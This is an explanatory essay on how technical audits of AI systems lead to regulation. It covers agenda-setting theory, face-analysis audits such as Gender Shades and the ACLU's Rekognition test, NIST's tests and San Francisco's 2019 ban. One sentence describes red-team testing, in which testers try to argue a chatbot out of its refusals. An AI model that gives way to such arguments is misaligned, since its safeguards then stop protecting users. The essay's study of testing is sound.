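# How technical audits of AI systems become triggers for regulation

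## AI audits and how problems reach lawmakers

An AI audit is a structured test of an artificial intelligence system's behavior or its effects on people, with results that the tester can report. Companies, universities, newspapers, campaign groups and public agencies run audits on products ranging from face-recognition software to chatbots. A finding may lead the company to change its product, a legislature to hold a hearing or, more rarely, a government to write a binding rule. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, and also examined work by journalists, civil society groups, law firms, consultancies and regulators. They judged that AI audits seldom lead to recalls, bans, new standards or changes in company policy. Their academic sample came from computing conferences and left out general journals such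 as *Science*, so some widely read audits may be missing.

The question of why governments take up a few problems and leave the rest alone is much older than AI. Most of the terms political scientists use to discuss it come from a book John Kingdon published in 1984.

### Kinds of audit, and who makes them

A demographic error study compares a system's error rates across groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex or age. Gender Shades (2018), a well-known example, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. A red-team report describes deliberate attempts to make a system produce harmful output or behaviour. For example, testers might try to argue a chatbot out of its refusals and record the wordings that worked. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards hold. In one design, some novices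 do a laboratory-planning task with a model's help, while others have only a search engine. The tester then measures the uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with ordinary resources.

Different types of audit give officials different kinds of evidence. A demographic error study provides a rate that officials can compare with other rates or a legal limit. A red-team report provides examples, often vivid ones, but they don't show how often ordinary users get the same output. A safety evaluation provides a measurement made under test conditions, and someone still has to infer what would happen outside them.

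Birhane and colleagues count a test as an audit only if the tester works separately from the people who built the system and the test is meant to hold someone accountable. A broader definition that includes developers' tests of their own models is better suited to studying regulation, because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access.

The developer has the fullest access, including to the model's internals, training data and unreleased versions. It also decides how much to publish. A hired auditor sees what the contract allows, and the company being audited often chooses and pays the auditor. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to commission audits of this sort. Outside researchers and journalists have no contract and usually no more access than a customer. Some government bodies have the legal power to demand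 documents, but Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) point out in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* that an authority may have to query a system as any user would.

User-level access limits what a finding can prove. In the procedure that Le Merrer and colleagues formalize, the auditor writes down a rule the system should obey, sends the system inputs, records the outputs and checks them against the rule. A single violation proves that the system breaks the rule. If N inputs produce no violation, the auditor can say only that violations turned up at a rate below one in N, because the possible inputs vastly outnumber any realistic number of queries. Outsiders can therefore show that a product fails much more easily than they can show that it is safe. They also run legal risks, because the test may breach the platform's terms of service or privacy law, and Birhane and colleagues add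 that companies may retaliate once the results are out.

Every audit needs a standard to judge its measurements against. US employment regulators have a four-fifths rule, under which a hiring procedure looks suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the rate of the group selected most often. A hiring audit that uses this rule produces a number with a legal meaning. Many of the harms that auditors look for in AI systems have no such threshold, so whoever reads the finding must decide whether the number is bad and who should act on it.

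### Kingdon's three streams

For his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the American political scientist Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US federal health and transport policy. He wanted to know how a subject gets onto the agenda, the short list of problems getting serious attention from officials at a given time. He thought that noticing problems, comparing solutions and choosing among them go on side by side, in any order and largely among different people, rather than as successive steps. He adapted the idea from the "garbage can" model of organisations that Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1972. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes their description of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

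In an invented example, landlords in a large city use software to score rental applicants. A university team runs the records of several thousand past tenants through the software and finds that it labels 21 per cent of reliable payers over sixty as bad risks, against 9 per cent of reliable payers under forty.

In the problem stream, older people's difficulty in finding a flat is at first only a condition, something officials may regret without thinking it theirs to fix. It becomes a problem when people in and around government come to believe that government should act on it. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023), which applies Kingdon's framework to 63 US federal documents on AI, lists what advocates use to bring this about: indicators, focusing events and feedback from existing programmes. The 21 per cent figure is an indicator, a measurement that shows officials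 the size of a problem. But it can be described as age discrimination, as a software defect that the vendor will repair in its own time, or as a trade-off for protecting landlords against unpaid rent. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) gives the example of tobacco, which over five decades people have treated as a source of jobs and tax, as a legal product that individuals are free to use, and as an epidemic. *Framing the Problem* (Knaggård, 2013) calls the people who frame problems in this way knowledge brokers. An auditor who explains a finding in public is one of them, whether or not they are promoting a bill.

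The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists work on for years, often with some other problem in mind. Kingdon wrote of a "policy primeval soup" in which one person floats an idea and others object to it, trim it and combine it with something else. This process, which he called softening up, goes on at lunches and hearings, in circulated papers, and through draft bills that nobody expects to pass. To survive, a proposal has to look workable, fit the specialists' values, cost a tolerable amount, and stand some chance with the public and elected officials. In the invented city, a housing charity might have spent four years on an ordinance that began as a ban on scoring software. After landlords and the council's lawyers objected, it shrank to a duty on vendors to test for error gaps every year and publish the result.

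This slow work has to come early, because a group that starts writing its proposal when the headline appears will probably finish after officials have turned to something else. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may give a problem sustained attention only when they know a solution exists. If that is right, when an auditor reports a number without a remedy, the missing remedy may be the reason officials ignore the number.

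In the politics stream, officials need a motive and an opportunity to act. Kingdon looked at the national mood as politicians perceive it, pressure from interest groups and parties, and who holds office. Officials sometimes change their minds, but often they have a motive to act only after a change of government or a shift in the balance of seats. In the invented city, the university team plays no part in the election that replaces the chair of the housing committee, who had been close to the landlords' association, with a member who campaigned on rents.

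A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment can be joined. Joining them takes a policy entrepreneur, a person or group willing to spend time, money and reputation on a proposal. Here it is the charity's director, who reads the audit, rings the new chair and offers the figure and the draft ordinance together. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for the big wave. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, repeat the comparison to show that entrepreneurs can exploit their surroundings but not control them. Most windows close unused. When one opens and the evidence is still uncertain, officials may also use a rule of thumb. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, gives the example of the precautionary principle, the idea that government should restrict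 a possible danger before proof arrives.

### Why an audit is usually an indicator

Kingdon observed that indicators often need "a little push" before anyone in government attends to them, and that a focusing event can provide it. He used the term loosely, to cover disasters, symbols that catch on, and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, narrowed the definition in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, reproduces his version. It defines a potential focusing event as sudden and relatively rare, and as causing harm, or revealing possible future harm, to a definable area or community of interest. The public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time.

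The audit of the scoring software meets some of these conditions. It reveals harm to an identifiable community, older renters. But the harm is not sudden, because it had been going on for as long as landlords had used the product. People also learn of it at different times. The researchers know first, then perhaps the vendor, then the readers of a journal, and a council member may hear of it in a briefing a year later. The 21 per cent is an average over people, most of whom do not know that the software misjudged them.

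An audit normally gives officials an indicator of a problem and is unlikely to affect policy as a major disaster can. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in 1989, for example, broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Even events on that scale do not guarantee new policy. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues note that school shootings in the United States repeatedly capture attention but do not often lead to policy change. They also cite research in which windows for policy change open after experience with a problem has accumulated, seldom after a single disaster. Indicators such as audit findings can be part of that accumulation.

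The line between indicators and focusing events is not sharp. Indicators that pile up quickly can force an issue onto the agenda much as an event does. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues give the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic as examples. Several damaging audits within a month might have a similar effect. If the software had turned down a council member's own mother, Kingdon would have counted that as a focusing event. Birkland no longer would, since his 2019 conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, proposes to keep the term for things that happen at a definite time and place.

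### Venues, bursts of change and blame

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones followed eight issues in American politics across the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), an outline of their later book, describes long periods of slow change and short bursts in which arrangements that had protected an industry for decades collapsed. The outcome depends a great deal on the venue, the institution asked to act, because a city council, a court and a congressional committee can define the same issue differently at the same time. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) explains how a small circle of officials and interest groups keeps control of an issue by presenting it as dull or technical, and how excluded groups go "venue shopping" for a more receptive audience.

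Baumgartner and Jones's theory implies that a refusal in one venue is not final for an auditor, and that five years without a response are weak evidence that the sixth will be the same. It also implies that a finding in heavily technical language may suit the vendor, since it keeps the subject among specialists. As Cairney and Jones point out, Baumgartner and Jones differ from Kingdon in holding that a venue with no commitment to the existing policy may accept a radical proposal without years of softening up.

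Deborah Stone's article *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) examines the stories people tell about how a harm came about. *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter in an open textbook, lists her four types. An accidental story attributes the harm to fate or luck, and an intentional story attributes it to someone who knowingly caused it. A mechanical story attributes it to a machine, or to people acting like one, that did what its makers had set it to do. In an inadvertent story, someone acted on purpose but didn't foresee the result, through carelessness or ignorance. An audit finding that software makes more errors for older tenants could support an inadvertent story if the vendor trained the software on records with few older tenants, or an intentional one if the vendor's own tests had shown the gap and it sold the product anyway.

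Stone adds a reason to report causes along with rates. An auditor who publishes only the 21 per cent figure leaves the vendor to explain what caused it. Publishing an audit can also affect who is blamed later. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, drawing on Stone, note that officials can shift the blame for a disaster from human failure to chance if they can call it unforeseeable. A published audit makes that defence harder to sustain, so a finding that nobody acted on may still matter years later, when someone is harmed and a committee asks who knew about the problem.

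### The charge of hindsight

The main objection to Kingdon's theory is that it can explain any outcome afterwards but predicts very little. If the council passes the ordinance, an analyst can say that the window was open. If the council drops it, the analyst can say that the window had closed or that the proposal needed more softening. Birkland calls both his own theory and Kingdon's "entirely retrodictive", because nobody can know how much attention an event will get until its effects appear. The way scholars have used Kingdon's theory adds to the problem. Cairney and Jones reviewed 41 applications, most of them from a list handpicked by a leading proponent, and found that few engaged seriously with wider policy theory and some did not show a full grasp of Kingdon's own concepts.

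Zohlnhöfer and Herweg concede in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, a 2024 article for the book's fortieth anniversary, that much past work told stories instead of testing hypotheses. They answer that the theory now has a falsifiable core hypothesis: agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready to be joined and an entrepreneur promotes the change. They also cite agreed ways of measuring terms such as "window" and "stream", and a few statistical tests of parts of the theory. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes the same programme and explains that an international network of scholars took it up in response to the criticism.

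The reply is only partly successful. The hypothesis is testable if the researcher defines "ready" before looking at the outcome and includes proposals that died in the sample. But it is only about what is more likely, so no single case can refute it, and it gives no dates or odds. Someone with a finding can make better use of the theory by checking whether a draft rule exists, whether anyone with access to officials wants to promote it, and whether anyone now in office has a reason to agree. A "no" to any of these is informative, even though three "yes" answers would not justify a forecast.

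### A scale for what follows an audit

The scale below rates what followed each audit from 0 to 5 so that audits can be compared. The right-hand column continues the invented case, counting months from publication.

| Score | Outcome | The scoring software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No response | Months 0 to 3: the vendor and the city ignore the audit |
| 1 | Company changes its product | Month 4: the vendor retrains the software and the gap narrows |
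| 2 | Hearing or inquiry | Month 9: the new committee chair holds a hearing |
| 3 | Bill or formal proposal | Month 11: a council member introduces the charity's ordinance |
| 4 | Binding rule | Month 20: the ordinance takes effect |
| 5 | Rule enforced | Month 31: the housing department fines a vendor that skipped its yearly test |

An audit's score is the highest level that events have reached by a stated date. This audit scores 1 after six months and 4 after two years, so a recent audit may have a low score only because little time has passed. Events can skip levels. For example, the council could have legislated even if the vendor had never changed its product. Reaching a low level can also make a higher one less likely. At the hearing in month 9, the vendor will surely say that it has already fixed the fault, and some members will conclude that they have nothing left to regulate.

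The scores rank legal force, not benefit. The retraining in month 4 may have helped more older renters than the ordinance did, and a level 4 rule that no agency enforces may help none. A score also doesn't show that the audit caused what followed. This audit scores 4 after two years even if the council would have passed the same text without it. The charity had been working on its ordinance for four years before the university team published anything, and the election would have changed the committee chair anyway.

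## Producing a finding lawmakers can use: error rates in face analysis

An auditor makes the most important decisions before running the first test: whose photographs to use, which groups to compare, which companies to name, and what settings to choose. Opponents later search those decisions for weaknesses. Between 2017 and 2019, academic researchers and campaigners published three audits of commercial face software. Amazon publicly disputed two of them. A US government laboratory then ran a far larger test, which readers can use to check the claims of both the auditors and Amazon.

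### The parliamentarians' photographs

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested programs that label a photographed face as male or female. Their first problem was that the standard test sets contained too few darker-skinned people, especially women. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of IJB-A, a US government set, and 86.2 per cent of another popular set. Only 4.4 per cent of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women.

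The researchers built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. The portraits were public, the people in them were identified, and the six parliaments had high proportions of women. Because racial categories change from country to country, the researchers sorted people by skin type, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use to assess skin-cancer risk. A dermatologist decided each final label. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Combining skin type with sex gave four subgroups.

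In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives the percentage of each group that each product mislabelled.

| Group | Share of portraits | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3 | 20.8 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3 | 1.7 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
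| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Everyone | 100 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 10.0 |

The bottom row is the figure a company would normally quote, and it hides the gap because it is an average weighted by the size of each group. Given 1,000 portraits in the same proportions, Microsoft's product would misclassify 44 of the 213 darker-skinned women, 15 of the 250 darker-skinned men, 4 of the 233 lighter-skinned women and none of the 303 lighter-skinned men. That is 63 errors, or 6.3 per cent, so the company can truthfully advertise 93.7 per cent accuracy even though about 70 per cent of the errors fall on darker-skinned women, who are roughly a fifth of the people.

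The average also depends on the test set. In IJB-A, 44 of every 1,000 people are darker-skinned women, 160 are darker-skinned men, 202 are lighter-skinned women and 594 are lighter-skinned men. If Microsoft's error rate for each group stayed the same, the product's overall error rate on IJB-A would fall to about 2.2 per cent without any change to the software.

Microsoft's error rate was 10.7 per cent for all women and 12.9 per cent for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8 per cent for darker-skinned women. Splitting the results by one characteristic at a time would have missed that higher rate. An auditor has to choose such subgroups in advance and include enough people in each, because nobody can work out a subgroup's error rate from a published average.

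Some of the African portraits were worse photographs, which might have explained the gap in error rates, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and the sitters had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product made errors only on darker-skinned women there, mislabelling 23.8 per cent of them. This is fairly good evidence that photo quality didn't cause the gap. It doesn't show what did, and the researchers cautioned that skin colour itself might not be the cause. Darker skin could go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data, which none of the three companies described.

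### Naming the companies and testing again

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies a copy of the paper that did not name them. The *New York Times* reported the results on 9 February 2018 and linked to a version that did. Computer-security researchers follow a similar routine when they find a flaw. They tell the manufacturer privately, give it some time, and then publish the flaw, whether or not the manufacturer has acted. IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, and Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results alongside the original ones. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190.

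In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the new versions. They also audited two companies that the first audit had left out: Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition service to police, and Kairos, a small face-recognition firm. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 (%) | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 (%) | Gap between worst and best group, August 2018 (points) |
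|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | 31.4 |

All three named companies improved most on darker-skinned women, the group they had served worst, without getting worse results for other people. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon's product, meanwhile, mislabelled nearly a third of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

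The table suggests, but doesn't prove, that naming a company makes it act. Naming several rivals at once probably helped, since none of them would want to be the last with a bad score. But nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start, and the named companies may already have had updates under way. Comparing the named companies with unnamed ones is much better than a before-and-after measurement alone, but it isn't a controlled experiment.

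The re-test also does not show that the improvements would hold on other people's faces, because the paper described the portraits well enough for a company to reassemble them and tune its product to them. IBM replicated the audit and announced an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, when Raji and Buolamwini had measured about 17 per cent for the same product. The two parties had not agreed on a confidence threshold, so IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident, while the auditors counted every answer.

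### Twenty-eight members of Congress

A different audit had already led to a dispute about settings. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil-rights organisation, tested Rekognition on face recognition, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, the ACLU lawyer Snow (2018) reported that staff loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into the service and searched them for every sitting member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default match setting. In the test, which cost $12.33, Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested.

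Nearly 40 per cent of the false matches were people of colour, who made up about 20 per cent of Congress. Rekognition therefore falsely matched roughly one in ten members of colour and one in 25 of the others. Chance could explain some of the difference, because the rate for members of colour is based on only about 11 false matches. As Amazon pointed out, the mix of faces in the arrest photographs could explain more of it, because a database with many Black people offers more chances of a false match for a Black legislator.

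The ACLU's choice of test subjects was very effective at getting attention. Two of the wrongly matched members of Congress, Jimmy Gomez and John Lewis, wrote to Amazon's chief executive the same day to demand a meeting, according to the ACLU. The ACLU had manufactured a focusing event, in Kingdon's loose sense of the term. *Gender Shades* produced no comparable event, but it was a much stronger measurement. The ACLU tested only one product and didn't measure how often Rekognition found the right person.

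Amazon objected to the match threshold used in the test. Recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. Rekognition's default threshold was 80 per cent. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quoted a company spokesperson who called 80 per cent acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and who advised police to use at least 95 per cent. In a blog post, Matt Wood, an Amazon manager responsible for artificial intelligence, gave the figure as 99 per cent. Amazon re-ran the test on a larger set of photographs and said the false matches disappeared.

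The objection is reasonable, since a test at the wrong setting doesn't show how the system performs in careful police work. But the ACLU used the default setting, and Amazon's own representatives disagreed about the right one. Zero false matches is also less impressive than it sounds, because any recognition system can achieve it with a high enough threshold, though it will then miss more true matches. The main question was which threshold police officers used, and neither the ACLU's test nor Amazon's re-run measured that. Auditors can preempt this objection by reporting results at several thresholds, including the default and the one the vendor recommends.

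### Amazon's reply to the researchers

When *Actionable Auditing* came out in January 2019, Amazon mainly argued that Raji and Buolamwini had tested the wrong thing. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood explained that labelling a face male or female and matching it to another photograph are separate features that use different technology and training data, so a poor score on labelling can't show that matching is poor. Wood also said the researchers had used an outdated version and had not stated a confidence threshold. In its own test of the newest version, on 12,000 images, Amazon had found no significant difference in labelling accuracy across six ethnic groups.

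ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019) took the same position, calling the press allegations "more fiction than fact". ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank that generally opposes restrictions on new technology. About 45 AI researchers disagreed and asked Amazon in an open letter to stop selling Rekognition to police, as Computerworld reported in *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*. None of these responses included a new measurement of facial recognition itself.

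### The government's own test

That measurement came in December 2019 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, which tests face-recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots and pictures from visa and immigration applications and border crossings.

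They reported two kinds of error separately. A false positive matches photographs of two different people, and in police work it can point to an innocent suspect. A false negative fails to match two photographs of the same person, who can often try again. False negative rates typically differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of ten to more than 100. On good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. African American women had elevated false positive rates in searches of an FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots, according to the agency's announcement, quoted in Price (2019), *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*.

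Several algorithms from China had low false-positive rates for East Asian faces, reversing the usual pattern, and Grother and colleagues thought the faces in the developers' training data might be the reason. In one-to-many searches, which compare one photograph with a whole database, a few highly accurate algorithms, including some from the large suppliers NEC and Idemia, had no detectable false-positive gap.

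The NIST test supports Amazon and ITIF on the narrow point that classifying sex is not identifying a person. Grother and colleagues said that the gender-labelling studies had not evaluated recognition, although people had widely cited them as if they had. But the larger inference that the worry about recognition was unfounded was wrong, because the test found large demographic gaps in many recognition algorithms too.

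Amazon was partly right about thresholds. A stricter threshold reduces false positives for everyone, but nearly all operators apply a single threshold to all groups, and at any single threshold false-positive rates still differed between groups. Some investigators set no threshold and ask the software for a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for an officer to look through. The advice to set a 99 per cent threshold doesn't apply to these searches. Neither does a gap in false-positive rates, since every search for someone who isn't in the database returns 50 wrong faces, and the result depends on the officer.

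Nobody outside Amazon confirmed or refuted the claim that the latest Rekognition was free of bias. Amazon had said that the service could not be downloaded for testing elsewhere, so NIST's results cover only other companies' products. Those results contradict any critic's claim that face recognition is always biased, and Grother and colleagues advised buyers to find out how their own algorithm performs on their own images.

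They also said that no one had formally specified how large a gap is tolerable in any biometric application, so a legislator has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule for judging a hundredfold gap.

### Where the gaps stand now

Accuracy has improved greatly since 2019, but large relative gaps between demographic groups remain. NIST's running summary, *FRTE Demographics*, was last updated in March 2025. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold to give about three false positives in 100,000 comparisons overall, then calculates the false positive rate for each combination of region of birth, age and sex.

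The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* analyses those results. The best-performing algorithm produced 358 times as many false positives for West African women over 65 (about one in 50) as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 (about one in 15,000). Across the ten best performers, the false positive rate averaged about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and was about 4.6 times as high for women as for men. Some developers had reduced the gap from one version to the next, while others had let it grow. Grother (2026) gave an example from one-to-many search in the June slides *Face Recognition*, with false positive rates of one in 16 for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

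The most extreme ratios are the least reliable, because a ratio between two small groups magnifies the noise in both. Buolamwini (2024), in *Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, cited a worst-case ratio of more than 3,000 for the algorithm that then headed NIST's list. The top-ten average is more reliable than either that figure or 358. The Federation also quotes the chief scientist of a leading vendor, who puts the racial gap in practice at around 1.5. The scientist has an interest in a low figure, but also has access to real-world data that NIST lacks.

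A large ratio matters little if both error rates are tiny. Someone unlocking a phone is unlikely to notice the difference between one failure in a million and 20 in a million. But police also search with blurred pictures from security cameras. Errors are far more frequent with these images, and few people have measured the gaps in error rates. NIST's test uses photographs like those taken at a passport desk, so it fits border control well and police investigation poorly. The Federation suspects that the gaps grow as the images get worse.

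### How a repair can weaken the case for a law

*Gender Shades* quickly reached level 1 on the outcome scale, since all three companies changed their products within about six months of receiving notice. The changes helped people whom the software would have mislabelled. But as in the invented tenant-scoring case, they also made things harder for anyone who wanted legislation, because the 34.7 per cent figure described a product that IBM no longer sold.

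Industry groups soon made a broader form of this argument from NIST's data. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* stressed that the most accurate search algorithms had undetectable differences between groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* made the same point directly to policymakers, adding that the best-known US government systems already used some of the highest-performing technology. An official can conclude from this that agencies only need to buy carefully. No source shows that a particular bill failed because of this argument, but it gives already reluctant legislators a respectable reason not to act.

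The same evidence can support a law, depending on what the law would require. If a company halves its error rate within months, the industry can no longer argue that a performance standard is technically impossible to meet. The companies also fixed only what the audit had measured. All three improved their gender labelling in 2018, but a year later NIST found large gaps in recognition across the industry. A law requiring companies to test every new version on the task customers will use it for, and to publish results by group, would have caught what the one-off audit missed. If an auditor has drafted that requirement beforehand, the company's fix does less to weaken the case for a law.

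Fixing a system can create new problems. To make its data more diverse, IBM assembled a collection of faces from Flickr photographs whose owners had never agreed to their use in face recognition.

Improvements in accuracy don't weaken a case for regulation based on surveillance. Buolamwini told the US Commission on Civil Rights in 2024 that "even flawless facial recognition" would be dangerous, because more accurate software makes it easier to track people. San Francisco's 2019 ban on use by city agencies applies regardless of an algorithm's accuracy. Members of Congress introduced several bills (level 3) on face recognition and automated decisions in 2019 and 2020, but none passed. After the racial-justice protests of June 2020, IBM left the market, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. These were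 large concessions, but they were voluntary and the companies could withdraw them.

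## Judging whether an audit caused a law: San Francisco and after

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to ban face recognition by city departments on 14 May 2019. The press had reported on *Gender Shades* fifteen months earlier, and the ACLU had run its test on members of Congress ten months earlier. This timing suggests that the audits led to the law. Testing this means asking whether the finding came before the proposal, whether the sponsors or the legal text cited it, whether the proposal would have existed without it, and whether the remedy matches the finding.

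### What each answer can settle

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single outcomes. They list the possible explanations and look for evidence that would fit one better than the others. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests for such evidence. Failing a "hoop" test rules an explanation out, while passing it only leaves the explanation possible. Passing a "smoking-gun" test confirms an explanation, while failing it only weakens the explanation. A "straw in the wind" test makes an explanation slightly more or less likely. A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, but researchers rarely find one.

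Timing is a hoop test, which can rule out a cause but cannot confirm one. An audit published after a proposal cannot have prompted it, although it may have helped the proposal pass. An audit published earlier may still have had nothing to do with the proposal.

A citation is usually only weak evidence that an audit caused a law, a "straw in the wind." Sponsors quote whatever helps their case, including studies they first heard of after making up their minds, and a legislator may act on a briefing without ever mentioning it. A dated memo in which the drafter says they included a clause because of a particular study would be much stronger evidence, close to a "smoking gun."

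Nobody can observe what would have happened without the audit, so an answer to the third question has to rely on indirect evidence, such as earlier drafts or similar laws passed before the research. If the same text existed before the audit, the proposal did not depend on the audit's finding.

When a law's remedy closely matches an audit's finding, the match can confirm that the audit caused the law. For example, a requirement to report error rates by skin tone would be hard to explain if no one had measured them that way. An audit may still have caused a law that doesn't closely match its findings, because legislators can respond to a high error rate by banning the product.

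Collier warns against treating the four kinds as rigid, and in a 2019 addendum he recommends newer work that uses probabilities instead. The invented figures below illustrate that approach, starting from even odds that an audit shaped a law. Each row is a separate piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the audit shaped the law (%) | Chance of finding it if not (%) | Probability that the audit shaped the law, if the evidence is there (%) | The same, if it is missing (%) |
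|---|---|---|---|---|
| The audit came before the proposal | 100 | 60 | 63 | 0 |
| A sponsor cited the audit | 90 | 70 | 56 | 25 |
| A clause repeats the audit's own groups and measure | 40 | 4 | 91 | 38 |

The citation is only weak evidence that the audit caused the law, since sponsors would often have cited the audit even if it hadn't. The matching clause is much stronger evidence because it would seldom appear by coincidence.

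### The number-plate reader and the model ordinance

*San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019), a Bloomberg report, traces the city's ban to a false arrest caused by a different technology, a camera that reads number plates. The report dates the arrest of the driver, Denise Green, to 2014, but that is the year of an appeal ruling in her case. The ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), gives the date of the stop as 30 March 2009. A police camera misread one digit of Green's plate and flagged her burgundy Lexus as stolen, although the plate it reported belonged to a grey truck. No officer checked the plate by eye. At least four officers drew guns on Green, a 47-year-old Black woman with no criminal record, and handcuffed her on her knees. The appeal judges ruled that a jury could find the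 stop unlawful, and the city eventually paid $500,000 to settle.

The week after the ruling, Matthew Cagle of the ACLU of Northern California used the case to argue for enforceable rules on police surveillance equipment. He pointed out that San Francisco had bought the plate readers without a formal policy requiring officers to verify a result. That November, Conley, Cagle and colleagues (2014) published a model ordinance for California's cities and counties in *Making Smart Decisions About Surveillance*. The ACLU of California's *ACLU Launches CA Campaign to Curb Surveillance* described the ordinance as a way to guarantee public debate before agencies used drones, plate readers, face recognition and similar tools, and reported that San Francisco supervisor John Avalos planned to introduce it.

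Other places acted before San Francisco. Berkeley passed an oversight ordinance in 2018, and the City of Berkeley's council paper *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019) calls San Francisco's law "modeled upon Berkeley's". The Tenth Amendment Center (2019), a group that campaigns for limits on federal power, traced the wording to the ACLU's model and counted at least nine other municipalities with similar laws. In November 2018, San Francisco's voters approved Proposition B, a privacy policy sponsored by Supervisor Aaron Peskin. Peskin introduced the surveillance ordinance two months later, and Cagle helped draft it.

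Most of the ordinance therefore fails the timing test. Its main provisions require a department to get the supervisors' approval before acquiring or using surveillance technology, an idea published more than three years before *Gender Shades*. Green's case fits these provisions much better. It came first, the ACLU's lawyer cited it, and according to Mehrotra the law also makes police confirm a plate reader's result with the state before detaining anyone.

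The face-recognition ban was new. Berkeley's 2018 ordinance had none, and its council took up the idea only in June 2019, after San Francisco had acted. The audits therefore pass the timing test for this one clause.

There is also fairly good evidence that the ordinance's supporters cited audits. VentureBeat reported that Peskin, on the day of the vote, cited both the ACLU's test of Amazon's software and the use of face recognition to track Uighurs in western China. Many supporters had cited audits at a committee hearing the month before. Peskin's fact sheet, *"Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance" & Facial Recognition Ban*, mentions "numerous research studies" on misidentification of women and people of colour, after listing concerns raised by civil-rights groups, members of Congress, shareholders and technology workers.

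The findings in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' ordinance *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) cite no study or error rate. In the one finding on face recognition, the Board predicts that the technology will "exacerbate racial injustice" and threaten people's freedom from "continuous government monitoring".

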